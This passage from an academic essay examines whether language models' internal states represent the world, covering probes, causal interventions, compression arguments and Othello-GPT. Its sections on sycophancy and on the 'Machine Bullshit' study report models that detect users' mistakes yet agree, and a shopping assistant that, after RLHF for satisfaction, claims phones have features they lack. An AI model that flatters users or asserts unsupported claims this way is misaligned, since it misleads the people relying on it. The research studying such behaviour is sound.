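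Another way to compare two models is to train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both and shows which features they share. Earlier studies had found features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) showed that the method itself could make features falsely appear to be exclusive to that model. With an improved version, the researchers still found features specific to the chat model, including one for false information and several for different reasons to refuse. Editing these features changed the model's behaviour.

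The feature for false information is the most interesting for Coelho Mollo and Millière, because it suggests that chat training can change how a model handles truth. But chat training includes instruction tuning, so the feature may not come from preference fine-tuning at all. It might also respond to something narrower than falsehood, such as wording that often accompanies a correction.

### When only the use of a state changes

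Several studies suggest that later training mainly changes how a model turns its internal states into an answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their later versions. In a test with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including the base models. But the answers of several base models didn't reflect this information, and later training corrected them. In another test, the models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The probes still distinguished the texts well, but later training made the answers worse on average.

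The results on negated statements provide part of the evidence Coelho Mollo and Millière need. In some models, information about the world was present but had little influence on answers. Training increased that influence, so the information did not already play the same role before training. But in the two models where Laubrock compared successive stages on this test, the correction had already appeared after instruction tuning, before any preference fine-tuning.

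Laubrock also trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B several times on the same 20,000 conversations, varying only a small set of added judgements about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Adding about 2,000 correct judgements of news texts made the model better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but made it mistake human chat messages for AI ones and vice versa. On the chats, its answers followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the base model. The most natural explanation is that training made the model's answers depend on an existing internal state that distinguished human from AI writing in news but was reversed for chats.

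This shows that a marginal procedure can matter, because a small amount of training can determine which existing information a model's answers use. It also shows that training may not select for exactly what the labels describe. The labels were about authorship, but the state may have tracked a feature of style that happened to correlate with authorship in newspapers. The state misrepresented the chats if its function was to track authorship, but it may have been right about them if its function was to track the style.

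### Signals that the answer overrides

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked inside language models for signs of whether they fail to notice a user's mistake or detect it but agree anyway. The study focused on attention heads, the separate units that make up a model's attention mechanism. In all twelve models tested, which came from five companies, many of the heads that responded most to false statements also responded most when a user held a wrong opinion. Disabling these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate at which it agreed with users' mistakes from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging facts on their own hardly changed, from 69% to 70%.

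Pandey then trained two models with DPO on 1,000 pairs that rewarded them for not giving in to the user. As a control, Pandey gave the same models sham DPO on neutral pairs. The real training reduced agreement with mistakes from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The internal signal barely changed. Pandey measured it by how well a probe for sycophancy could also detect false statements, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The real training changed this score by less than 0.026 and the sham by less than 0.002.

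The signal survived DPO, but it also survived the sham training, which did not reward keeping it. Its survival is therefore no evidence that DPO kept the signal because it helped the models resist users' mistakes. Pandey's training method makes this even clearer, because it freezes the original parameters and learns only a small addition to them.

A comparison of two released models gives better evidence that later training changed how the model uses the signal. Meta built Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B from the same base model but updated the later training. The older version agreed with users' mistakes 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5%. When Pandey removed the direction associated with sycophancy, agreement rose by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. This shrank the gap between the models from 35.5 points to 19, so a good part of the improvement seems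 to depend on that direction. The rest must have another cause. Meta's update also wasn't a controlled experiment on preferences.

Researchers disagree about whether resisting a user and detecting falsehood use the same internal signal. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found that the two were largely separable in Gemma-3. Strengthening a direction for truthfulness made the model's answers more accurate but did little to stop it from changing them under pressure. Strengthening a direction for resisting pressure made the model change its answers less often but did little for accuracy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training after pretraining may separate the signals. In chat versions of Llama, probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies. They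 did better in the base versions but still scored below 0.75.

If a model tracks facts and user pressure in separate states, rewarding it for standing firm may strengthen the state that tracks pressure without affecting the one that tracks facts. The model could then give more true answers even though training had selected for something closer to stubbornness. Testing it on questions where the user is right would help distinguish stubbornness from better tracking of facts, because a stubborn model would resist correct objections too.

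### Rewarded for ignoring the facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model's claims depend less on what it has been told. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models as shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. A customer might ask for a phone that supports 5G. The assistant had a table of product features, but the customer could see only the price. The table sometimes listed the cheapest phone as having the feature, sometimes listed it as lacking the feature, and sometimes had no entry for it.

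| What Llama-3-8B's table said | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| the product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| the product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the model claimed the feature 76 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't. Afterwards the difference was 30 points, so the table still influenced the model's output, but much less.

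The researchers also compared the models' claims with what they call internal belief, the probability a model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between these probabilities and the model's explicit claims. It is 0 if claims follow the probabilities perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. It is also 0 if the model always claims the opposite, because a consistent liar's claims still depend on what is true. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

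A multiple-choice answer is still an output, so this result shows a gap between two ways of asking a model something, which is weaker evidence about internal states than a probe or a causal intervention would be. But the claims themselves clearly changed, roughly as the update rule predicts. Customers who can't see whether a phone supports 5G are happier to hear that it does, so training weakens the connection between the table and the answer.

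Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument doesn't apply to this kind of fine-tuning, because the reward wasn't for accuracy. But the experiment rules out a simpler version of their premise, that fine-tuning strengthens whatever carries information about the world. The model had information it needed to describe the phones correctly, yet the reward made its claims depend less on that information.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

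None of these studies runs the same preference fine-tuning on accurate and on shuffled judgements and then measures what the model's answers depend on. Pandey's sham control comes close, but it used neutral pairs, and Pandey measured how well a signal survived. Laubrock's experiment measured how the answers used existing information, but it relied on examples to imitate rather than preferences.

A suitable experiment would fine-tune copies of one instruction-tuned model on a large set of paired answers about, for example, capitals, matched for length and confidence. One copy would be trained on comparisons in which the true answer always wins. Another would be trained on the same pairs with the winners assigned at random. A third would be trained on the preferences of people who share some common mistakes, such as believing that Sydney is Australia's capital. The training would otherwise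 be identical.

Before training, the researchers would identify a state that carries information about which city is the capital. After training, they would remove or reverse that state in each copy and measure how much the log-odds of the true answer fall. A larger fall in the copy trained on true answers than in the copy trained on random winners would show that accurate preferences had made the model rely more on the state. An equal fall in both would suggest that accurate preferences had not changed that reliance. If accuracy rose without greater reliance on the state, that would suggest something else had caused the improvement.

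The copy trained on people's mistakes would help determine what the state tracks. People are usually right about capitals, so on most questions its training would match that of the accurate copy. On questions where the training differs, researchers could see whether the state still favours the true answer or now favours the popular one, and which of the two the model outputs.

To test for maintenance, researchers could damage the state, for example by weakening the parameters through which later layers use it, and then start fine-tuning. If comparisons that reward true answers restored the connection and random ones didn't, that would show that training can protect the state because of the information it carries. The repair would have to use the original state, since the model might instead learn a new route to the same answers. A positive result wouldn't persuade anyone who, like Yetman,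 thinks that information and use are sufficient for representation, because on that view the state already represented something before the damage. For those who think that functions come from maintenance, the result would provide evidence of the state's history that they couldn't get by comparing finished models.

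## How next-token prediction could select states that track the world

A base model has had no preference fine-tuning, so no judge has rejected its answers for being false. If any of its states refer to things in the world, pretraining must have selected them because they carry information about those things. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can happen in limited domains, though more tentatively than they make the case about fine-tuning.

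### A standard that ignores truth

The next-token loss for a single prediction is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 30% of the pages that complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" name Sydney and the other 70% name Canberra. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q).

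The loss is lowest at q = 0.3, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of about 1.39, more than twice as high. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards naming the wrong capital 30% of the time, and a model that started out more accurate than its corpus would become less accurate.

The model can reduce its loss further by tracking who is writing. Suppose half of the pages are encyclopedia entries, which always name Canberra, and half are travel blogs, 60% of which name Sydney. A model that tells the two apart can reduce its loss from 0.61 to about 0.34 by naming Sydney even more often on the blogs.

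The model may still have a state that tracks where Australia's parliament meets. Even a model with perfect information about the capital would minimise its loss by matching the mistakes in the text. So truth can't be the standard for the model's outputs in pretraining. If truth is a standard for anything, it must be a standard for the internal states that help produce those outputs.

### Tracking the world as a means

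After preference fine-tuning, a model's ultimate functions may include describing the world accurately, with token prediction, its proximate function, as the means. The pretraining loss includes no goal beyond prediction, so an argument from pretraining has to treat tracking the world as a means of predicting tokens.

Edge detectors got their function because detecting edges helped animals leave more offspring, which is what natural selection favours, even though that criterion doesn't mention edges. Similarly, a loss defined only over tokens leaves open how a model's states helped reduce it.

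Put as a series of premises, the argument is:

1. Which token comes next often depends on the situation that the text describes.
2. People can describe the same situation in many ways, so there are far more sentences than situations.
3. Tracking the situation therefore takes fewer parameters than memorising the sentences.
4. Training favours states that let the model predict more text with the parameters it has.
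5. If training keeps a state because it tracks a situation, and the model uses it for that reason, the state refers to that situation.

A corpus might describe a room that contains 10 objects, each in the drawer, the cupboard, the basket or the box. If writers have 30 ways of saying where something is, such as "The key is in the drawer" and "You'll find the key in the drawer", they can write 10 × 4 × 30 = 1,200 different sentences. A model that memorised the sentences would have to store all 1,200, whereas one that tracked the room would need 30 templates and 10 variables, one for the place of each object. An eleventh object would add 120 sentences to memorise but only one variable to track.

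In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) suggests how training could find such variables. He compares training to an experiment that changes one circumstance at a time to see what makes a difference. Across many stories about the room, replacing "Anna" with "Ben" leaves the later sentences about the key unchanged, while replacing "drawer" with "box" changes them. With enough variation in the corpus, gradient descent can separate the circumstances that affect the later text from those that don't. Pietsch adds that the causal structure a model finds in text matches the world only if developers choose an adequate corpus.

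### A cheaper alternative to tracking

Comparing tracking only with memorising overstates the benefit of tracking. A model could instead learn the 30 templates, the 10 nouns and the four places as grammar, without learning where anything is. It could then produce all 1,200 sentences, so most of the saving in the example comes from grammar, not from tracking the room.

Such a model would still have to guess the last word of "The key is in the". If the four places are equally common, guessing adds 2 bits of loss per sentence. But the model could use a shortcut, such as repeating the place that the story last mentioned near the word "key". Suppose the shortcut is right 95% of the time and the model divides the remaining 5% of its probability equally among the other three places.

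| What the model uses to predict the place | Average loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | 2 bits |
| the place last mentioned near "key" | 0.37 bits |
| where the key is | 0 bits |

The shortcut provides most of the improvement. Tracking does better only in stories such as "Anna put the key in the drawer and the letter in the box, then swapped them", where the place last mentioned near "key" is the wrong one. If the corpus contains few stories like this, training does little to favour a state that tracks the key over one that tracks nearby words. The premise about efficiency must therefore be that tracking is more efficient than memorising and also better than the shortcuts.

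### The appeal to compression

Coelho Mollo and Millière support the premise with a result about file compression. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* how to use any model that predicts text to compress files without losing information. The method, arithmetic coding, gives probable tokens short codes and improbable ones long codes. A token with probability q adds −log₂ q bits, so a token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 adds 10. Apart from a small overhead, the length of the compressed file equals the model's total loss on the text, so a model with a lower loss compresses the text better.

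Coelho Mollo and Millière add that when a structured part of the world generates complex data, the most efficient compression breaks the problem up according to the causes that produced the data. Pietsch reports that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly thinks that predicting the next word drives a model to learn the hidden laws behind its data and so to build a world model.

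The mathematics alone doesn't support this further step, because it applies to every compressor. The common program gzip, which works largely by replacing repeated strings, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size, while Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%. Llama 2 must have found many regularities that gzip missed, but the percentages don't show whether they were regularities of grammar, style or geography. Delétang and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed small patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size, while the image format PNG compressed them to 58.5%. Chinchilla is unlikely to have done this by tracking the objects in the photographs.

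The equivalence is also looser in practice than the slogan *Language modeling is compression* suggests, because a good compressor does not necessarily make a good language model. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) points out that language models built from compressors predict poorly, even though compressors built from language models do well. The paper's theorem matches good language models with good compressors of a restricted kind, which it calls monotone.

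The size of the model is a more serious problem for the argument. Restoring the compressed Wikipedia file requires Llama 2, whose parameters take up 14 gigabytes. Counting them raises the compressed size from 8.9% of the original to 1,408.9%. The next-token loss corresponds to the 8.9% figure and includes no penalty for parameters. If a model had room for either the 1,200 sentences or the 10 variables, and both predicted the corpus equally well, the loss would therefore be the same.

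*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that a model's own size becomes negligible once it compresses enough data. With 10,000 gigabytes of text instead of one, Llama 2's parameters would add only 0.14 percentage points to the compressed size as a share of the original. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, though for a reason that has little to do with the equivalence between prediction and compression. A 14-gigabyte model can't memorise 10,000 gigabytes of varied text, so it has to find regularities. Memorising sentences also doesn't help it predict new ones. Limited room and new text both favour economical solutions, but these can include shortcuts that don't track the world.

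### The information bottleneck

Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied to neural networks in 2015. Let X be the text so far, Y the next token and Z the model's internal summary of X. The best summary minimises

I(X; Z) − λ · I(Z; Y),

where λ sets how much prediction matters compared with brevity. The first term is the information that the summary keeps about the text, and the second is the information it provides about what comes next. In a story about the room, a good summary would drop the phrasing of "You'll find the key in the drawer" and keep the drawer.

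The principle describes the ideal summary for a system under pressure to be brief. It doesn't show that language models are under that pressure, because the next-token loss rewards only the second term. The principle also doesn't favour facts over other things that predict words. For the travel blogs, the ideal summary would keep the fact that the author probably thinks Sydney is the capital.

### Which distinctions are worth keeping

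Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, derived exactly what a model loses by failing to distinguish two situations. Let W be the actual situation, C the preceding text, Y the next token and X what the model retains about W. The lowest loss it can reach is

L* = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the situation, such as whether a writer will call the capital Sydney. The second is the extra loss from distinctions that the model fails to make. If it retains only that the key is in the drawer or the cupboard, it has to split its prediction between the two words. This adds 1 bit of loss whenever the key is in one of those places, or 0.5 bits on average. The extra loss is zero only if the model distinguishes every pair of situations that lead to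 different text in the corpus.

This gives Coelho Mollo and Millière something more precise than the analogy with compression, because it connects the loss directly to situations in the world. It also limits what pretraining can select for. If no text depends on which way up the key is lying, treating both positions as the same doesn't raise the model's loss, even though a person in the room could see the difference.

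Some distinctions affect the text but hardly repay the trouble. Suppose there are two drawers, and the key is equally often in each. Writers say "top" or "bottom" 10% of the time and just "drawer" otherwise. Telling the drawers apart then saves only 0.1 bits per sentence, while remembering which one it is takes 1 bit. Under an explicit penalty for complexity, Dalla Riva shows, a model should keep such a distinction only if

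saving in prediction > price per bit × bits needed to remember it.

Here the model should merge the two drawers if the penalty is above 0.1. Dalla Riva uses the penalty to model a preference for simplicity, and leaves open how strong that preference is in gradient descent. His theorem is about the lowest loss, and he says explicitly that it doesn't show that ordinary training reaches that loss.

If training does merge situations in this way, a model's states may not match human concepts. A model might have a state for the key being in one of the drawers, but none for either drawer in particular. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest on the Brains Blog that the contents of a model's states may be partly or fully "alien", because training selects for whatever matters to prediction. It is therefore risky to infer from a model's fluent use of "top drawer" that it has a state about the top drawer.

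### The co-occurrence objection

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the ICML paper that also criticises the argument from fine-tuning, draws the stronger conclusion that activation vectors and features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, because language models have trouble meeting the requirement about selection history. Cojocariu has a related worry about teleosemantics itself. He argues that the theory gained its credibility from animals that had no language and were selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when philosophers apply it to systems selected for producing adequate language.

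Some behavioural evidence seems to support the objection. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues recommend "the teleological approach", which explains a language model's behaviour by starting from the task it was trained to do, predicting text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, they found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so a system that simply followed it wouldn't show this difference.

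Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that sensitivity to word patterns can be a means of fulfilling worldly functions, since those patterns contain so much information about the world. But the loss doesn't give a base model a worldly goal, so the reply for pretraining should instead be that tracking the world can be a means of predicting words. GPT-4's results are compatible with this, since a model could combine information about a situation with information about which words are common, and should do so to minimise its loss.

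Whether the reply succeeds against the ICML paper depends on what "co-occurrence statistics" means. In a narrow sense, these are counts of which words appear near each other. A model that relied only on such counts would predict "drawer" for a key that had been in the drawer for most of a story and had just moved to the box. Whether pretrained models do better is an empirical question. In a broad sense, co-occurrence statistics include any regularity in text. Anything that helps a model predict text then counts, including tracking where the key is. The claim becomes true in this sense, but it no longer rules out that the states are also about keys.

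Williams describes a version of the problem that this distinction does not solve. A model's states may match some structure in the world only because they match another structure that better explains the model's behaviour. In the room, that other structure would be a complicated pattern in the sentences. If the key moved but the sentences stayed the same, training would produce the same model.

The same was true of raters' beliefs, and the answer is similar. When the text is reliable, the key's location explains why writers chose the words they did and what their sentences have in common. "You'll find the key in the drawer" and "Anna put the key away with the spoons, where it still is" share few words, but both are true because of where the key is. A purely textual description of the state would have to list such sentences and everything that could happen later in a story to make them out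 of date. Neander likewise takes a visual state to represent the dog rather than the light it reflects, which varies greatly with the dog's posture and the weather.

A state that tracks where the key is would be about the world only where the descriptions depend on real situations. If the stories are fiction, the room and the key don't exist, and an author's imagination explains the sentences. The state then tracks a situation described in text.

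### Where the selecting happens

Dalla Riva also questions whether gradient descent is selection at all. He calls training within a single run "developmental optimisation" and compares evolution to the way developers copy, adapt or abandon whole models. Teleosemanticists who allow learning to create functions can accept this without changing their argument. Those who require selection among competing individuals would have to look at developers' choices instead. Developers also judge models by test results and by what users like, so success would no longer depend on next-token prediction alone, and the argument would no longer be about pretraining alone.

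One of Dalla Riva's experiments shows how the two processes can interact. He trained very small transformers to predict code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets, and varied how much of the training code kept its brackets. Models trained on code without brackets didn't distinguish balanced brackets from shuffled ones. When 10% of the code had brackets, the models assigned clearly higher probability to the balanced version, although nothing in their training labelled it as correct. He then let models reproduce according to how well they made this distinction. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets in their training rose from 47% to 89%, because models that learned from more of this code made the distinction better. The experiment shows that prediction can produce distinctions that weren't labelled in training, but since brackets are part of the text,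 it doesn't show that any of these distinctions track something outside language.

### Where the argument holds

The remaining argument requires two conditions. First, the text must depend closely on a real state of affairs, so that different facts would usually have produced different text. Second, tracking that state of affairs must improve prediction more than the available shortcuts do, by a large enough margin to justify the parameters it uses.

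Board games meet both conditions unusually well, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of games. The pieces and positions are fixed, and explicit rules determine which moves are legal. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that ordinary text is messier and that few rigid rules govern it.

Some text about the physical world is almost as constrained. Tide tables list the times and heights of high water at a port for each day. The tides depend mainly on the positions of the moon and the sun, so a model trained on enough tables might predict their entries more easily by tracking those positions than by memorising the numbers. It could instead copy the previous day's entry with a small change, but the errors would add up. The people who compile the tables choose formulas that predict the tides, and sailors would soon complain if the tables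 were wrong. So although a state that helped the model could be said to track the formulas, there would be a good case that it was about the moon if it varied with the moon's position and the model used it to predict high water.

The belief that dogs see only in black and white is at the other extreme. People have repeated it for decades without checking, so text on the subject would be much the same whatever dogs could see. Tracking dogs' vision would not help a state predict such text. Most subjects lie in between, and a model's states could be about the world when the subject is capital cities but only about what people say when it is nutrition.

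### Examples in the prompt

In-context learning lets users get a model to do a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that it could give a model's states worldly functions while the model is running, or "on the fly", as *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* describes it. Their example is an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 the names of some colours with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in each, then asked for the codes of other colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a task whose standard of success depends directly on how the world is.

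A function requires a history of selection or learning, but a model produces its answer in a single pass through its layers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this pass may itself involve learning. They cite Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequence prediction and found that the networks learned to perform a form of gradient descent on the examples in the input.

A small calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and then gives 3. To fit the rule y = wx, start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors. With step size η, the result is

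w = η · Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ.

If η is 0.2, w becomes 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. For a new input x, the prediction is η · Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx), a sum of the earlier answers weighted by how well each earlier input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sum, so it can do the equivalent of a training step without changing any parameters.

It is less clear that large language models work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2024), objected that earlier studies had used models trained specifically for in-context learning, or hand-constructed weights. In LLaMA-7B, which was pretrained on natural text, they found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the outputs differently and weren't equally sensitive to the order of the examples. Some other learning process could still occur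 in the forward pass, but these results remove the best reason for assuming that one does.

Even if a forward pass does perform gradient descent, it corrects the mismatch with the examples in the prompt. If a prompt pairs Turkey with Istanbul and Australia with Sydney and then gives Brazil, the answer that fits is "São Paulo", because the examples pair each country with its largest city, even if the user meant to ask for capitals. The size of a city is also a fact about the world, but the model can only use information about it that it already has. After the model answers, nothing in the pass shows whether São Paulo really is larger than Rio de Janeiro.

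Dalla Riva makes the point formally. A model's parameters determine the set of situations it can distinguish under at least one prompt, so changing the prompt can't enlarge that set. This follows almost immediately from the definition, but it means that examples in a prompt can't supply a distinction that training left out. At most, they can give an existing state a use that lasts until the conversation ends.

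## Evidence that text-trained models track what the text describes

If the argument from pretraining is right, some models should contain states that track the situation a text describes, such as where a key is in a story, and should use them to predict the next word. Researchers look for such states with probes and causal interventions. The best-known results come from a small model trained on transcripts of a board game, and the evidence from ordinary language models is more limited.

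### What a probe shows and what an intervention adds

A researcher could look for a state that tracks the key by running a model on thousands of stories, recording its activations at the end of each one, and labeling them with the key's actual location. She would train a probe on most of these examples and test it on the rest. If the probe correctly predicts where the key is in the new stories, the activations carry information about its location.

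A high score can mean little if the answer was easy to get from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows. The probe's share of the gap between them is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose the place last mentioned near the word "key" is correct in 80% of the test stories, and a careful reader could always work out the answer. A probe that is right 82% of the time has covered only a tenth of the gap between 80% and 100%, so the model may just be keeping track of nearby words. Covering nine tenths of the gap would take 98% accuracy.

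A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself. If the activations only recorded the words of the story, a large enough classifier could learn to track the key's location from those words, even though the model had not. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it only computes weighted sums of the activations, but it can still pick up information that the model never uses.

A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the state that a probe finds. The researcher leaves the story unchanged but edits the activations to match a story in which the key is in the box instead of the drawer. If "box" then becomes the more probable next word, the model uses the state. In the three-part test for reference, probes provide evidence about whether the model has the information, and interventions provide evidence about whether it uses that information. Neither method directly shows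 why training kept the state.

### A model trained on Othello moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with four discs in the centre at the start. The players, black and white, take turns adding a disc. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times without anyone playing on its square again. A transcript lists only the squares where the players moved, so it never states the colour of any disc.

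In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in such transcripts. They gave it no rules and no picture of a board. Each of the 60 playable squares was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4. One version of the model learned from 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose legal moves at random. Another learned from championship games between people, of which the researchers had about 140,000.

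On games outside the training data, the top-ranked move of the model trained on synthetic games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the model trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised its games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

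They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at best, while the same kind of probe got more than 25% wrong on an untrained network. So the probes couldn't reconstruct the board from just any network that had received the moves. Still, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself from information that the model had only put in a convenient form.

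The interventions are stronger evidence. Suppose a player has a disc on A4, the opponent has one on B4, and C4 is empty. The player can move to C4, because this traps the disc on B4. If the disc on B4 were the player's own, this line would no longer make C4 legal. Li and colleagues made this kind of change inside the model by adjusting its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They repeated the edit in later layers, which would otherwise have drawn on unedited activations.

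To score the result, they compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, they created boards that no legal game can reach, and the model averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. Since no legal transcript leads to these boards, the model can't have memorised what usually follows them.

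### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT uses one direction in its activations for discs that belong to the player whose turn it is and another for the opponent's. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour.

| Method | Best accuracy |
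|---|---|
| Always guess the most common state of the square at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction can identify black discs throughout a game. The linear probe for colour scored about as well as it would have by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc, since discs cover roughly half the board on average. The relative code also suits the task because, as Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are where, regardless of their colours.

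Hazineh and colleagues found that the probe worked even on a single-layer model. Garg's point about floors applies here, because a program that recorded who had played each disc, and never changed a colour, would already get many squares right. In the full model, the probe's accuracy rose from 90.9% in the earliest layer to 99.6% in a late one. Nanda and colleagues could also read off which discs the latest move had flipped, so the model wasn't just recording who had played where.

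A linear code makes the intervention simple. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, one adds a multiple α of the "mine" direction d to the activation x:

x′ = x + αd.

This edit left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the board and reduced the average number of errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Because such a simple edit has the predicted effect on the model's moves, the board is unlikely to have existed only in the probe.

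The model can also find legal moves without relying on the full board state. From about the middle of a game, it sometimes represented the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough once few squares are empty. For example, an empty square surrounded by discs is often a legal move. But edits to the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors.

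There is also a good case that training kept the state because it tracks the board. Untrained networks lack the state, and it improves the predictions the network is trained to make. Othello-GPT was also trained in a single phase with one objective, so no earlier phase with a different objective could account for the state. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions acquired the function of carrying information about the board.

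### Many small rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that Othello-GPT seems to track the board by combining many local rules. It can't update the board one move at a time, as a person following a transcript would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. When somebody has played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, for example, one rule shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent owning them. The rule is sometimes wrong about B4 or C4, and later layers then correct it.

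Other rules connect the board to the next move. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For 75.2% of these patterns, Lin and colleagues found an individual neuron in one of three layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly. Disabling such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average. Some neurons responded mainly to how many moves had passed, which is useful because corner moves can't be legal at the start of a game. A later study, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), describes a two-step process in which the model updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves.

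Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the model has no single concise algorithm. That concerns how the model computes the board and leaves open what the resulting state represents. A surveyor can draw a good map of a coast from thousands of separate measurements. One commenter on the post added that even an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a computer ran them all at once.

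Local rules matter more for reliability. A rule that works in most games may fail in an unusual one, and the model's internal board state will then be wrong unless other rules correct the error. On a selection-based theory, this error counts as misrepresentation if the rules worked often enough in training to explain why training kept them.

### When the games change

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 3% and 6% after training on synthetic games and to between 22% and 37% after training on championship games.

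Yuan and Søgaard consider their results stronger evidence of an internal board than the earlier probes. Their main evidence is that pairs of models had similar activations after a linear mapping between them, with scores from 69% to 97%. But two models could be similar because both encode the list of moves in the same way, and the study included no interventions. The study convincingly replicates the finding that the models can play legally, but it adds much less to the evidence that they use a board.

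The championship version of Othello-GPT raises a more serious difficulty. Nonlinear probes could read its board with an error rate of about 9%, but *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes later tests by Vafa and colleagues that found problems with this version. Different openings can lead to the same board, where the same moves are legal, yet the model predicted a move after one such opening that it rejected after another. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal moves, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The synthetic version didn't have these problems.

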